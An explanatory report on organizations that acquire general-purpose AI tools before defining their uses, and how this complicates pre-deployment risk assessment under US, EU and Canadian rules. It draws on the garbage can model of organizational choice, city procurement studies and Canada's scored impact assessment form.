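# Solution-First AI Adoption and Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment in Organizations

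## What a risk assessment needs to know before an AI tool is deployed

Solution-first adoption means acquiring or switching on an AI tool before deciding what to do with it. For example, a company buys chatbot licences for all its staff, or an agency turns on the assistant that came with its office software, and people look for uses afterwards. Many organizations also carry out pre-deployment risk assessments, which examine a system's possible harms before anyone uses it in real work. Assessors normally start from a known use and consider what could go wrong with it, but there may be no known use if the organization chose the tool first.

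### Tools, uses and the records of them

A general-purpose tool is an AI product, such as a chatbot or an office assistant, that people can use for many tasks its buyer has not listed. A use case is a single defined task that particular people do with an AI tool, with known effects on particular others. One tool can have many use cases. For example, US federal agencies have reported 102 AI uses that run on some version of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, according to GovExec (2026).

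Uses inside companies vary at least as widely. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, used an automated classifier to sort 8.7 million messages from 973 organizations that had subscribed to ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product, for about six months. In a given week, more than half of active users used it for documentation or technical writing, nearly half for technical digital work, and large shares for legal, financial or planning tasks. A substantial number of messages fitted none of the main categories. The authors work for OpenAI or under contract to it, and the categories are coarse. "Legal work" could mean background reading or a letter to a customer, a difference that matters a good deal when assessing risk.

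A tool's risks are easier to assess when it has a narrow purpose. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the software tools AI systems use to take actions, contrasts a cryptocurrency transfer tool, whose uses and risks are clear, with a tool that operates a web browser and can download either a necessary file or malware.

The official US definition of a use case is looser than the one above. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, defines it in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) as "the specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" to further an agency's work, so buying a product can qualify. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) describes a Department of Energy entry for the purchase of Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's workplace chatbot,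 to give research and technical staff access to language models and code generation in a secured environment. That description identifies the product and who can use it, but not a task or anyone outside the department whom a task might affect.

A use-case inventory, also called an AI register, is a list, often public, of the AI use cases an organization has or plans. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US federal inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. The 2025 form includes the question "What problem is the AI intended to solve?", which is hard to answer if nobody had a problem in mind.

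An impact assessment is a structured, documented form of risk assessment that identifies who a use affects, how badly, and what reduces the harm. The current US version, set out in OMB's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires an agency to document the AI's intended purpose and expected benefit, whether the data suit that purpose, the potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer who took no part in the development must comment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. Purpose comes first because an agency can't judge whether its data suit a purpose it hasn't chosen.

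OMB requires these assessments only for high-impact AI, a US federal category since 2025. It covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for what an agency decides or does, if the result has legal force or matters significantly for such things as people's rights, safety or access to government services. High-impact uses also need other safeguards, known as minimum practices, which agencies had to have in place by April 2026. Whether a use is high-impact depends on the part the output plays in the decision, so having a person check the output does not by itself take a use out of the category. This can be a fine distinction. For example, OMB presumes that AI serving as a principal basis for hiring decisions is high-impact, yet the government's personnel agency advised in August 2026 that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's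 *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

European law also ties obligations to how an AI system is used. Under draft European Commission guidelines, a system can count as high-risk if it falls into a use case listed in an annex to the EU's AI Act.

### One chatbot, two uses

Suppose a benefits agency buys a chatbot licence and could use it to draft either 5,000 internal meeting notes a month or 5,000 letters a month telling claimants whether they qualify for a benefit. Suppose also that 2% of the texts contain an error that matters in either use, and that staff who check the letters catch 70% of the faulty ones.

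| Per month | Meeting notes | Letters to claimants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texts drafted | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 2% |
| Faulty texts | 100 | 100 |
| Faulty letters that staff catch | n/a | 70 |
| Faulty texts that reach claimants | 0 | 30 |

The same tool, with the same error rate, can do more harm in one use than in another. A faulty note may waste a colleague's afternoon, but a faulty letter from an agency may lead someone to give up a claim to money they are owed, or to spend money that the agency later asks them to pay back.

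The number of faulty letters sent is the number drafted, times the error rate, times the share of faulty letters that staff miss: 5,000 × 0.02 × 0.30 = 30. Of these three factors, only the error rate depends much on the chatbot. If checkers grow tired and catch only 40% of faulty letters, 60 go out. If the agency pays for a better model that makes half as many errors, and staff still catch 70%, 15 go out. An assessor who examines only the product cannot calculate this number, because the volume of letters and the checking depend on how the agency works.

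The sum also doesn't show how serious the 30 letters are. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. An error rate is evidence about probability, but severity depends on what each claimant loses, for how long, and whether an appeal would put it right.

Even "letters to claimants" may be too vague a description. If the chatbot reads the file and works out eligibility, its output is plausibly a principal basis for the decision, and OMB's memorandum presumes that such a use is high-impact. If a caseworker has already decided and the chatbot only writes the letter, the agency could argue that the use falls outside the category, though the 30 claimants would get a wrong letter in either case.

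AI-generated meeting notes look safe only while they are used as meeting notes. OMB lets agencies report meeting summaries and first drafts collectively, as common office uses, unless a particular use is high-impact. But if a note of a case conference ends up in a claimant's file and someone relies on it to decide the claim, the use has changed even though the software is the same. OMB's memorandum defines a "significant modification" to include a major change in an AI application's context, scope or intended purpose that makes earlier evaluations misleading, but someone still has to notice the change. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* makes a similar distinction for record-keeping. Whether AI-generated text is a federal record depends partly on whether the agency relies on it in making decisions.

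The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for work that may involve patient information. For its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), the department's Office of Inspector General examined 135 prompts that staff had shared in an internal app and judged 79 of them clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summaries and 6 for other purposes. VA had classed neither tool as high-impact, and its AI leaders compared them to search engines. Yet VA had classed Ambient AI Scribe, a purpose-built product that listens to clinical visits and drafts notes for the medical record, as high-impact and applied the corresponding safeguards.

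The inspectors thought the search-engine comparison was flawed, because a search engine finds pages and a chat tool composes new text. They had used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other documents, and had checked its output against the originals. They judged their own use not to be high-impact. Their position is consistent, because summarizing an interview for an inspector and drafting a patient's record are different uses of the same product. The 79 prompts do not show how often clinicians used the tools in this way, and VA could not measure it.

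### What an assessor can examine without a use

A good deal of useful assessment can be done before anyone has settled on a task for the tool. Security is the clearest example. A federal information system needs a formal security approval, called an "authority to operate", and specialists can examine how a product stores data and controls access without knowing who will write what with it. OMB treats this approval as separate from accepting the risk of a use case. Das and colleagues point out that the approval can belong to a larger system, so it does not show that anyone reviewed the AI itself.

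A buyer can also check part of a tool's data handling by reading the contract to find out where prompts go, who can see them, and whether the vendor may train its commercial products on them. But the buyer cannot yet know how sensitive the prompts will be, because that depends on whether staff will be pasting in agendas to write up meetings or income records to write to claimants.

General error rates come third, with a larger caveat, because a rate measured on sample tasks may not hold for the real one. OMB's memorandum allows agencies without access to a model's code or data to test it by querying the service and observing the outputs, and a buyer could do some of this on sample tasks before choosing a real one. The benefits example uses a 2% error rate for simplicity, but a real chatbot would be unlikely to make exactly as many mistakes in eligibility letters as in meeting notes. VA OIG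 cites a study of AI-written clinical documentation that found a 1.5% rate of hallucinations, or false content presented as fact. The researchers rated 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning that they might affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. Anyone with the source material can count hallucinations, but to rate one as major, the researchers had to know that a clinician might act on the text.

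These are risks of the tool, whereas the risks of a use concern what happens to people because of a decision or action in which the AI played a part. OMB draws roughly the same distinction. Its definition of "risks from the use of AI" covers the safety, fairness and lawfulness of the resulting decision or action, among other things, but excludes the privacy, security and confidentiality of the data that go into the model. The causes it lists include using AI for tasks it suits poorly and repurposing it for a context nobody intended.

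An assessor who does not know what an AI tool will be used for cannot establish who it would harm, how badly, or whether those people could appeal. The assessor also cannot tell whether the tool would make matters worse. OMB asks agencies to compare the expected benefit with their existing processes. A chatbot that sends out 30 wrong letters a month would be an improvement if caseworkers writing by hand had been sending out 50, but not if they had been sending out 10.

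### The expected order, and the order in practice

The rules are written for an organization that starts with a problem, settles on a use of AI that might help with it, assesses that use, approves it and then deploys it. Canada's federal government, for instance, expects departments to get legal advice before they develop or buy an automated decision system, and to complete an impact questionnaire at the start of design and again before production (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*).

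In solution-first adoption, the organization first acquires the tool, perhaps after a security review, and gives staff access. Staff then find uses by experimenting, and any one use is assessed late or not at all. In a set of slides, VA librarians warn that new generative AI products appear every week and that the department cannot vet them all. They list two tools as approved and two more as allowed, and remind staff that allowed does not mean approved.

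A milder version occurs when an organization commits to AI in general and then looks for ways to use it. *Adopt-an-AI-Researcher* (2026) proposes a method for organizations that do not know where to start. In six weeks at an energy company, the method produced 41 use cases and two proof-of-concept demonstrations. An assessor brought in on the first day would have had none of these use cases to examine. Careful buyers face a similar problem to some degree, because earlier research reviewed by Chatterji and colleagues found that organizations keep discovering applications after they have access.

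If an organization doesn't record how it uses an AI tool from the start, those uses are hard to trace later. VA's inspectors searched the department's system for reporting medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and found no mention of AI. This is poor evidence that the chat tools had done no harm, because the system had no category for AI and VA couldn't tell which records were written with a chat tool.

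There are three main views on whether organizations should define an AI tool's use before approving it. The first is that they should, because assessors cannot identify the people at risk without knowing the use. The second is that organizations should try tools on a limited scale before settling their uses, because people learn what a tool does well and badly only by working with it. The third is that the order of steps matters less than incentives, because an organization that stands to gain from deployment and faces no penalty for a poor assessment can follow the steps in any order and still deploy the tool.

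## How organizations come to hold AI tools before they have uses for them

Organizations were buying things before deciding what to do with them long before chatbots existed. The best-known explanation is the garbage can model, in which decisions arise when problems, solutions, people and occasions for choice happen to meet. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, based it largely on seven studies of universities, but they also used the computer, then a new office technology, as an example. They called it "an answer actively looking for a question", and not only a solution that managers discover when they have trouble with the payroll. They also called a solution "somebody's product", a reminder that the search for a question is carried out by a person, often one with something to sell.

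### Four streams and three endings

The model describes what Cohen and colleagues called organized anarchies, which are organizations or single decisions with three features. The first is problematic preferences. The organization's goals are vague or contradictory, and its members often find out what they want by acting, a habit March defended in other work. The second is unclear technology, where "technology" means the organization's own ways of working. Members don't really understand why these produce the results they do, so they rely on trial and error. The third is fluid participation. People come and go, and the attention they give a decision varies over time. Cohen and colleagues thought these features were most obvious in public bodies and universities, but that every organization has them some of the time. They did not expect the theory to cover everything any one organization does.

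A textbook decision starts with a problem. Someone lists the options, works out the consequences of each, compares them with the organization's goals and chooses. In the garbage can model, four streams flow through the organization more or less independently:

- Problems are whatever worries people inside or outside the organization, from pay and status to a crisis in the news.
- Solutions are products and proposals that already exist.
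- Participants are the people who might take part, all of whom have other things to do.
- Choice opportunities are occasions when the organization has to produce a decision, for instance because a contract needs signing or there is money to spend.

Each choice opportunity is a garbage can into which participants throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time, so its contents depend a good deal on timing.

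An organization can make a choice in three ways. In resolution, participants work on the problems attached to the choice until they solve them. In oversight, they choose quickly, while the problems are attached to other choices, and solve none of them. In flight, problems delay the choice until they move to another one, and the organization can then decide without solving them.

### An AI purchase in the garbage can

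The benefits agency with the chatbot, for example, has to sign something before its office-software contract runs out in June, which makes the renewal a choice opportunity. The AI assistant that the vendor now offers with the package is a solution. The agency has many problems, including a backlog of claims and repeated complaints from people who can't understand its letters. The participants are an IT manager, a procurement officer and the head of claims, who attends the first meeting about the renewal but misses the second.

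If the agency renews before anyone mentions the backlog, it has acquired the assistant by oversight, because the assistant was in the package and nobody objected.

A decision by flight takes longer. The head of claims asks whether the assistant could help with the backlog, and the meetings drag on while people argue about whether it can read case files. Then the agency finds money for temporary staff, the backlog moves to the hiring round, and the agency approves the renewal with the assistant still in it.

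In resolution, the group works out that the assistant could draft letters to claimants, tests whether it drafts them well enough to free caseworkers for the backlog, and buys it for that purpose.

An assessor has a use to examine only in the last case. Flight may be the most misleading of the three, because the file can still list the backlog as the reason for the purchase. An official who later has to report to the federal inventory what problem the AI is meant to solve could copy that reason from the file, even though it stopped being true before the agency signed the contract.

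The backlog may also come back. Cohen and colleagues observed that universities often solve their problems, but rarely through the decision a problem was first attached to. Six months after the renewal, a team leader whose staff all have the assistant may well use it on the unanswered claims. A review tied to the purchase would already be over by then.

### How the simulation works

Cohen and colleagues also turned the idea into a computer program. Each run lasts 20 periods and has 10 participants. One choice and two problems enter in each of the first 10 periods, for a total of 10 choices and 20 problems.

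Each problem takes 1.1 units of energy to solve under a light load, 2.2 under a moderate one and 3.3 under a heavy one. The participants together supply 5.5 units per period, which the program multiplies by a "solution coefficient" of 0.6, leaving 3.3 units of useful energy. Over 20 periods that comes to 66 units, which is in principle enough to solve all 20 problems even under a heavy load (20 × 3.3 = 66).

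In each period, every participant and every problem moves to the available choice that is closest to a decision. The organization makes a choice as soon as the energy spent on it reaches the amount its problems require. Under a moderate load, a choice with two problems attached requires 4.4 units. If all ten participants work on it, they supply 3.3 units in the first period and pass the requirement in the second. If both problems leave after the first period, the requirement drops to zero and the organization decides at once, which is called flight. A choice with no problems attached requires no energy, so the organization can make it by oversight.

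Cohen and colleagues ran the program 324 times, varying the load, the order of arrival, how energy was spread among participants, and which participants and problems could join which choice. On average, the simulated organizations made 9 of their 10 choices and left 12.3 of their 20 problems unsolved. Only 40% of the choices resolved any problem, and even that share includes choices where some problems left and participants solved only the rest.

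| Share of choices that resolved problems | Open access | Hierarchical access | Specialized access | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light load | 38% | 61% | 65% | 55% |
| Moderate load | 4% | 27% | 60% | 30% |
| Heavy load | 35% | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| All | 26% | 37% | 58% | 40% |

Open access lets any problem attach to any choice. Hierarchical access lets important problems reach more choices than unimportant ones. Specialized access limits each choice to the two problems assigned to it, so problems cannot move to another choice.

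Specialized access is a bit like a rule that nobody may buy a tool without naming the problem it is for. It produced the highest share of resolutions at every load. But restricting access also tended to leave problems unattached to any choice for longer, and it usually slowed decisions. People who object to defining uses first make a similar complaint about real approval processes.

Important choices were less likely to resolve problems than unimportant ones. In the runs with a hierarchy, organizations used flight or oversight to make 86% of the important choices that arrived early, compared with 54% of the unimportant ones that did. Cohen and colleagues linked this to the common experience that big decisions in complex organizations seem to "just happen".

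### The critics and the rebuilt models

In *Recycling the Garbage Can*, Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001) reran the garbage can theory's computer simulation and found that its agents moved in lockstep, very different from the loose mixing in the verbal theory. They called the simulation and the theory incompatible, and thought the verbal theory was too weak a foundation for scientific progress and needed a fundamental overhaul.

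*An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Fioretti and Lomi, 2008) explains that participants and problems move in lockstep because they follow the same rule, so they tend to pick the same choice. When a flight happens, every problem and every participant leaves. The program then records a decision with no participants present, because the energy already spent still counts while the energy required has fallen to zero.

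The 1972 simulation also has no separate solutions in it, only the coefficient of 0.6. This is probably the most serious gap for AI purchases, because it leaves out the part of the theory that fits them best, the idea that a solution can exist before its problem.

Olsen replied that the design was deliberate, because it conveyed how members of an organization keep encountering the same problems without solving them. Fioretti and Lomi objected that if these repeated encounters are supposed to be a finding, the programmers shouldn't build them in. The sociologist John Padgett thought the herding was consistent with the verbal theory but not essential to it, and agreed that it drove a number of the original results.

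Fioretti and Lomi then rebuilt the model with participants, problems, choice opportunities and solutions as separate agents that move at random around a grid. Most decisions were still made by oversight, whatever settings they tried, and important choices were again the least likely to solve problems. The new model did not reproduce three of the eight original findings, including the finding that organizations solve important problems first.

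Decisions by oversight outnumber decisions by resolution in the rebuilt model because fewer things have to meet by chance. Oversight needs only a participant, an opportunity and a solution to land on the same square, while resolution also needs a problem and participants with enough energy to solve it. This makes the result very robust, but it also means the result follows almost directly from the assumption of random movement, which real organizations may not satisfy.

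Knudsen, Warglien and Yi studied how people move between choices in *Garbage Can in the Lab*, by having them play through a reconstruction of the original simulation. According to Glynn, Greve and Rao, in *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making*, the subjects went to the choice closest to a decision, which is the 1972 program's rule, 57% of the time, and to the one furthest from a decision 34% of the time. Moving at random solved more problems than either the program's rule or the human subjects.

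Critics of garbage can theory have built their own models. In *Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory*, Bendor and Shotts (2012) found that their model gave testable predictions even though behaviour in it could be chaotic in the short run. The predictions depended on how much people's preferences conflicted, what they paid attention to and how often they made mistakes.

We can't estimate from any of these simulations what share of real AI purchases solve a problem. The 40% figure describes a computer program with a known flaw. The theory does offer a plausible mechanism and a useful warning that making a decision doesn't necessarily solve a problem.

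### Why people go around a reviewer

Glynn and colleagues' version treats the organization as a set of queues. Problems arrive at random, staff work on them one at a time, and the time each takes varies at random. This makes it possible to calculate results with formulas instead of running simulations.

Suppose staff must send each solution to a manager for approval. Solutions arrive at an average rate of λ per month, and the manager can handle μ per month. In Glynn and colleagues' formula, the average time a solution spends with the manager, including the wait, works out as

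1 / (μ − λ).

Suppose an AI reviewer can assess 10 tools a month. If 8 requests arrive each month, each takes half a month on average. At 9 requests a month, the average rises to one month, and at 9.5 it rises to two. When a reviewer is nearly at capacity, a little more work makes reviews much slower.

Suppose staff bypass the reviewer for half of the 9.5 requests. The remaining 4.75 take about six days each, and everyone gets an answer sooner, including the people who followed the rule. Glynn and colleagues see some good in employees weighing the rule against the need for a timely solution, but warn that unapproved solutions may not suit the organization's goals, or may serve the employee's own interests instead. Skipping the assessment of an AI tool may also harm people, often outside the organization, who gain nothing from the shorter queue.

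### Data scientists in three banks

Joshi and Chakraborty's *AI in the Garbage Cans* applies the model to AI. It is based on a study of data scientists and managers who worked together on AI models at three large banks between 2018 and 2020. The study drew on about 600 hours of on-site observation and informal interviews, 67 formal interviews, and documents including code and slide decks.

Managers formulated a problem and then looked for an efficient way to solve it, while data scientists looked for patterns in the bank's data, modelled them, and treated what they found as solutions to problems the business might have. Both groups thought they were being rational. In terms of the garbage can model, the banks employed people who normally produced solutions before anyone had identified a problem.

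This is good evidence that solution-first work can be routine and respectable, and can happen without a pushy vendor or a careless buyer. However, the evidence comes from only three banks and predates ChatGPT. The data scientists were also building models in-house, and it is much easier to see how a pattern found in loan data could be used than how a general-purpose assistant could be.

Joshi and Chakraborty also see a benefit in letting data scientists work this way, since they may discover goals that managers had not thought of. The risk is that a team dominated by data scientists will pursue clever solutions to problems the business doesn't have.

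Their simulation adds less. It puts managers and data scientists into teams, gives them energy to spend on problems, and subtracts some of it as "conflict waste" when their approaches differ. Conflict therefore lowers the useful energy by design. In four of the five problems in the results, the random waste included to represent other inefficiencies was larger than the conflict waste.

*Data Scientists in the Garbage Cans* (Joshi, Chakraborty and Zbaracki, 2025) uses a model closer to the 1972 original. Adding data scientists to the model reduced decisions made by resolution and increased those made by oversight and flight. Generative AI, added as a go-between, helped data scientists and the other participants converge when their approaches were moderately diverse, but not when they were extremely diverse. These results also come from a model, and nobody has yet measured the same outcomes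 in a bank.

### Purchases that skip the usual steps

How a tool gets into an organization often depends on ordinary things, such as who holds a purchasing card. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in technology or innovation departments. All seven cities were using AI from outside vendors, and five had no capacity to build their own.

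A full purchase followed six common steps, though not every city took all of them. The city set out its needs in a request for proposals, vendors replied in detail, and staff scored the replies. In one city's software purchase, ten evaluators scored each proposal from 1 to 15 on several criteria, then met to pick three finalists for a live demonstration. The city and the winning vendor negotiated a contract, which the council had to approve in some cities, and the city then had to oversee the vendor's work.

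Even this process has problems. Cities had to sign a contract before they could use systthat vendors kept behind a paywall, and after harms appeared, three employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. In one chatbot purchase, the buyers never discussed false answers with the vendor. The usual technical reviews covered things like security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems, but normally not whether the AI worked well enough for its task. Still, a request for proposals at least makes someone write down what the city needs.

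Many AI tools never go through one. Johnson and colleagues describe several other ways in, each of which leaves something out.

| How the tool arrives | What drops out of review |
| --- | --- |
| Free tool, or one priced below a set threshold | The request for proposals and the contract negotiation. The city takes the vendor's standard terms, and in some cities no one outside the department hears of it. |
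| Another government's contract, which the city joins ("piggybacking") | A new competition and, often, the chance to add terms about AI. |
| Donation | The competition and, in many cities, the procurement department's involvement. |
| AI feature added to software already under contract | The purchase decision itself, and any review that depends on one. |

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire AI through such alternative routes more often than through a full competition. The interviews make this plausible, but the researchers did not count purchases, and their sample leans towards large cities that they reached through personal contacts. Purchases might be hard to count. One employee believed their city had never bought anything related to AI, while colleagues knew it had.

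Cities differ a lot in how many acquisitions they review. One IT director said his city had little control over purchases below its threshold and often didn't know about them. Another city centrally reviewed anything that involved an outside company, including gifts, on the grounds that a donation still comes with a contract and a description of the work.

### Why a price threshold misses risk

A procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that thresholds exist to "triage risk" by dollar value. Giving larger contracts more scrutiny makes sense if the main risk is that the city wastes money or an official steers a contract to a friend, because more money is at stake.

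The harm from an AI tool doesn't depend on its price in the same way. In the benefits example, the estimate that 30 faulty letters a month would reach claimants didn't use the licence price. Suppose 25 caseworkers need licences at $30 a month each, or $9,000 a year, and the agency's threshold is $10,000. The agency would have to go through the full process to buy $15,000 of new desks, but a manager could buy the licences with a purchasing card, even though 360 faulty letters a year would reach claimants.

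A low price can come with extra risk. Johnson and colleagues report that an employee of one city used a free transcription tool without a proper system of consent for data collection. This could have exposed residents' information or sensitive government business, and the vendor might also have used that data to improve its models. Another city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. The data company Palantir gave New Orleans predictive policing software, which can affect whom the police stop, as a "philanthropic gift".

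Near-free licences raise the same difficulty for a whole government. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for US federal agencies, announced that OpenAI would provide ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. A few days later Anthropic offered its Claude chatbot at the same price, and Google then offered Gemini for less than 50 cents per agency.

An agency that accepts such an offer still needs a security approval, and OMB's rules still apply to any high-impact use, but the agency largely avoids the budget request. An official who wants several million dollars for software normally has to explain what it is for, while hardly anyone has to justify spending a dollar. The agency has to decide whether the tool is worth its ordinary price only when the offer ends, and by then staff may have built their work around it. In the terms of the garbage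 can model, a very low price lets an agency make a choice before any problem is attached to it.

### Reviews that do not wait for a purchase

Three of the seven cities had responded by setting up an AI review outside the purchasing process. An employee who wants an AI tool fills in a form or opens a ticket, and specialists look at the request. Because the review doesn't depend on a competition or a contract, it can also cover free and cheap tools.

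AI review still depends on somebody telling the reviewers. One city put its review inside the central online system it already used for purchases, and an employee there was fairly confident it would catch any AI system. Such centralization was uncommon. Elsewhere, technical staff typically got involved only after a formal competition had begun, so a department that used a purchasing card could buy a tool without involving them.

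The reviewers also need the power to refuse. One IT leader turned down a purchase after the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. She could do this because her city's policy made the AI review a required approval. In other cities the reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendors had not met the city's standards. Often the assessments' only immediate effect was to encourage staff to reduce the risks identified.

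Review capacity was also short, so reviewers sorted requests into low and high risk to save time for the sensitive ones. One said that a low-risk request could be through review by the next day. This sorting is sensible if reviewers can tell which requests are low-risk, but for a general-purpose tool with no stated use, they may be judging risk from little more than the product's name.

The cities' assessments also differed in what employees needed to start them. Employees could complete some from a "purpose statement", a description of what the AI was for, before the city had chosen a vendor or system. For others, they needed a particular system to assess, because the assessments included questions about its performance.

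With a purpose statement, an organization can assess a planned use before it has a product, whereas a security check examines a product that may not have a use yet. If staff at the benefits agency wrote that they wanted AI to draft letters telling claimants whether they qualify, an assessor could already ask who would suffer from a mistake and how they could appeal. The assessor couldn't measure the error rate until there was a chatbot to test. A purpose statement written after the purchase to fit the tool is less useful, because it may list uses that sound reasonable while staff go on to find others.

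AI features that arrive under existing contracts are harder to deal with because no employee requested them. Employees in several cities struggled to switch off AI features in office software and other essential systems, and some vendors refused to let cities opt out of new features. One city was uncomfortable with Zoom's AI notetaker and stopped paying for the video-meeting service, but a city can't easily do the same with its email software. If a feature in such software can't be switched off, the city has to accept it or replace the whole system, so assessing the feature alone is unlikely to change the outcome.

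### Orders to use AI

Sometimes an organization's leaders push staff to adopt AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo telling all staff that he expected them to use AI. Teams that wanted more people or resources would first have to show why they could not do the work with AI, and the company would add questions about AI use to its performance reviews.

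An order like this doesn't have to override a company's security or privacy rules, but it changes who has to justify a decision. Employees would ordinarily have to explain why they want to try AI on a task, whereas Shopify's rule makes teams that want to hire explain why AI can't do the work. The order also doesn't name the tasks, so nobody could have assessed them beforehand. Employees have to find uses themselves, and an upcoming performance review gives them a reason to do it soon.

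Top-down AI mandates are familiar enough in design work that *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (Cha, Wieczorek and Wong, 2026) included one among the three hypothetical workplace scenarios in its workshops. The scenarios drew on themes from earlier research with designers. The participants were 15 user experience designers, who work out how a product should look and behave for its users, at companies in the United States, Canada and South Korea. Each chose one scenario to consider. A hypothetical exercise with 15 people can't show how common such mandates are or how often staff obey them.

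The workshops are more informative about what happens after a tool arrives. The designers used AI for some things and avoided it for others, weighing the time it saved against their own skills, the rigour of the work and the question of who would be responsible for the result. Compliance requirements and organizational norms also affected what they did. Cha and colleagues therefore describe adoption as a continuing negotiation rather than a single event. This makes it difficult to time an assessment meant to come before deployment, since a team that settles its uses through months of small decisions may never reach a point where the use is fixed and the work has not yet begun.

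## The view that the use must be defined before the tool is approved

Some people think a team that settles its uses month by month should stop, write down one use, and have it assessed before continuing. First, until an organization has chosen a use, an assessor has to leave the questions about people blank or guess the answers. Second, if the assessment waits until staff rely on the tool, the assessor can see what they do with it, but the organization has already paid for licences, trained people and told its board that the project is going well. Acting on a critical finding would then mean taking away something staff rely on.

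Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *The Situate AI Guidebook*, argue that teams grow reluctant to explore alternatives once they have invested in an idea, and that later repairs are unlikely to help much if the team misunderstood the problem. They cite Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which ran a fraud detection system called MiDAS for more than two years before realizing that it had wrongly flagged over 90% of its cases. MiDAS is a good example of the harm of finding out late, but a weaker example of the need to define a use, because the agency knew that it wanted to detect fraud.

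### How Canada scores a use

Canada's federal government applies this view through a scored form, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Departments must complete it for automated systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The current form has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which maintains the form, weights each question by how much risk it adds or removes.

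| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project (reasons for automating, public scrutiny, legal authority) | 10 | 22 |
| System (who built it, what it can do) | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm (secrecy, how easily people can explain it) | 9 | 15 |
| Decision (what kind of decision it supports) | 1 | 8 |
| Impact (effects on people, how long they last) | 20 | 52 |
| Data (personal information, sources, security) | 16 | 55 |
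| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Measures to reduce risk | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

A department adds up its risk points and its mitigation points separately. If the mitigation points reach 80% of the maximum, meaning at least 62 of 77, the department deducts 15% from the risk score. Otherwise the risk score stands. The final score as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level.

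A project with 49 risk points, or 29% of the maximum, is at Level II. If it has 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 49 × 0.85 = 41.65, or just under 25%, and it drops to Level I, but with 61 it stays at Level II. The sharp cut-off is a little odd, but the small discount is sensible because it prevents a department from using good record-keeping to turn a very risky use into a Level I project.

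The level determines which safeguards the department needs. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* set out requirements that included these:

| Level | Score | Expected impact | Outside expert review | Who may decide | Approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 0–25% | Little to none | None | The system alone | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | At least one expert | The system alone | None |
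| III | 51–75% | High | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision | The department's most senior official |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | At least two experts | A person makes the final decision | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Staff training also increases with the level, from none at Level I to recurring courses at Level IV, where the department must check that staff complete them. At the higher levels, the department must give an explanation to anyone it refuses a benefit. The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

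No score on the form stops a project by itself. A Level IV score makes the project slower and more expensive, and ministers could refuse to approve it, but the form mainly determines how much care a department must take with a system it already wants.

### From answers to a level

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how this works for a defined use. The department recalculates employment insurance claims when new information arrives. This has created about 300,000 tasks a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a model to predict whether each old recalculation would raise the claimant's benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It could then close the cases where the model predicted no change and have officers work on the others.

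| Area | Points | Where they came from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 2 | Without the system, the service would be slow or inefficient |
| Decision | 1 | It concerns social assistance |
| Impact | 9 | 2 for supporting an officer's decision, and 1 each for seven answers describing small, brief or reversible effects |
| Data | 18 | 4 for using personal information, 2 for using it in decisions about the same people, 4 for combining sources, 4 for connecting to other systems, and 4 for the data's security level, control and collection |
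| **Total** | **30** | |

The department used an older version of the form, on which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat set maximums of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points. The project had 30 risk points, about 24% of the maximum, and 29 mitigation points, or 63%, which was too few for the discount. This put it at Level I, so the department did not have to get expert review, notify claimants in advance or give staff special training.

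Three more points would have put the project in Level II, so the answers about harm mattered. The department chose the lowest option for effects on people's economic interests, though it acknowledged that the model might label a claim "no change" when the claimant was owed more money. It also reported that the model identified no-change claims accurately "at a rate of 90%". If this means 90% of the claims with that label need no change, the department would wrongly close 10,000 of every 100,000 claims labeled "no change", some of them underpayments. If it means the model finds 90% of the no-change claims, the figure doesn't measure how many other claims are wrongly given that label. The department did plan random spot checks, and an officer would recalculate a claim if the claimant asked about it.

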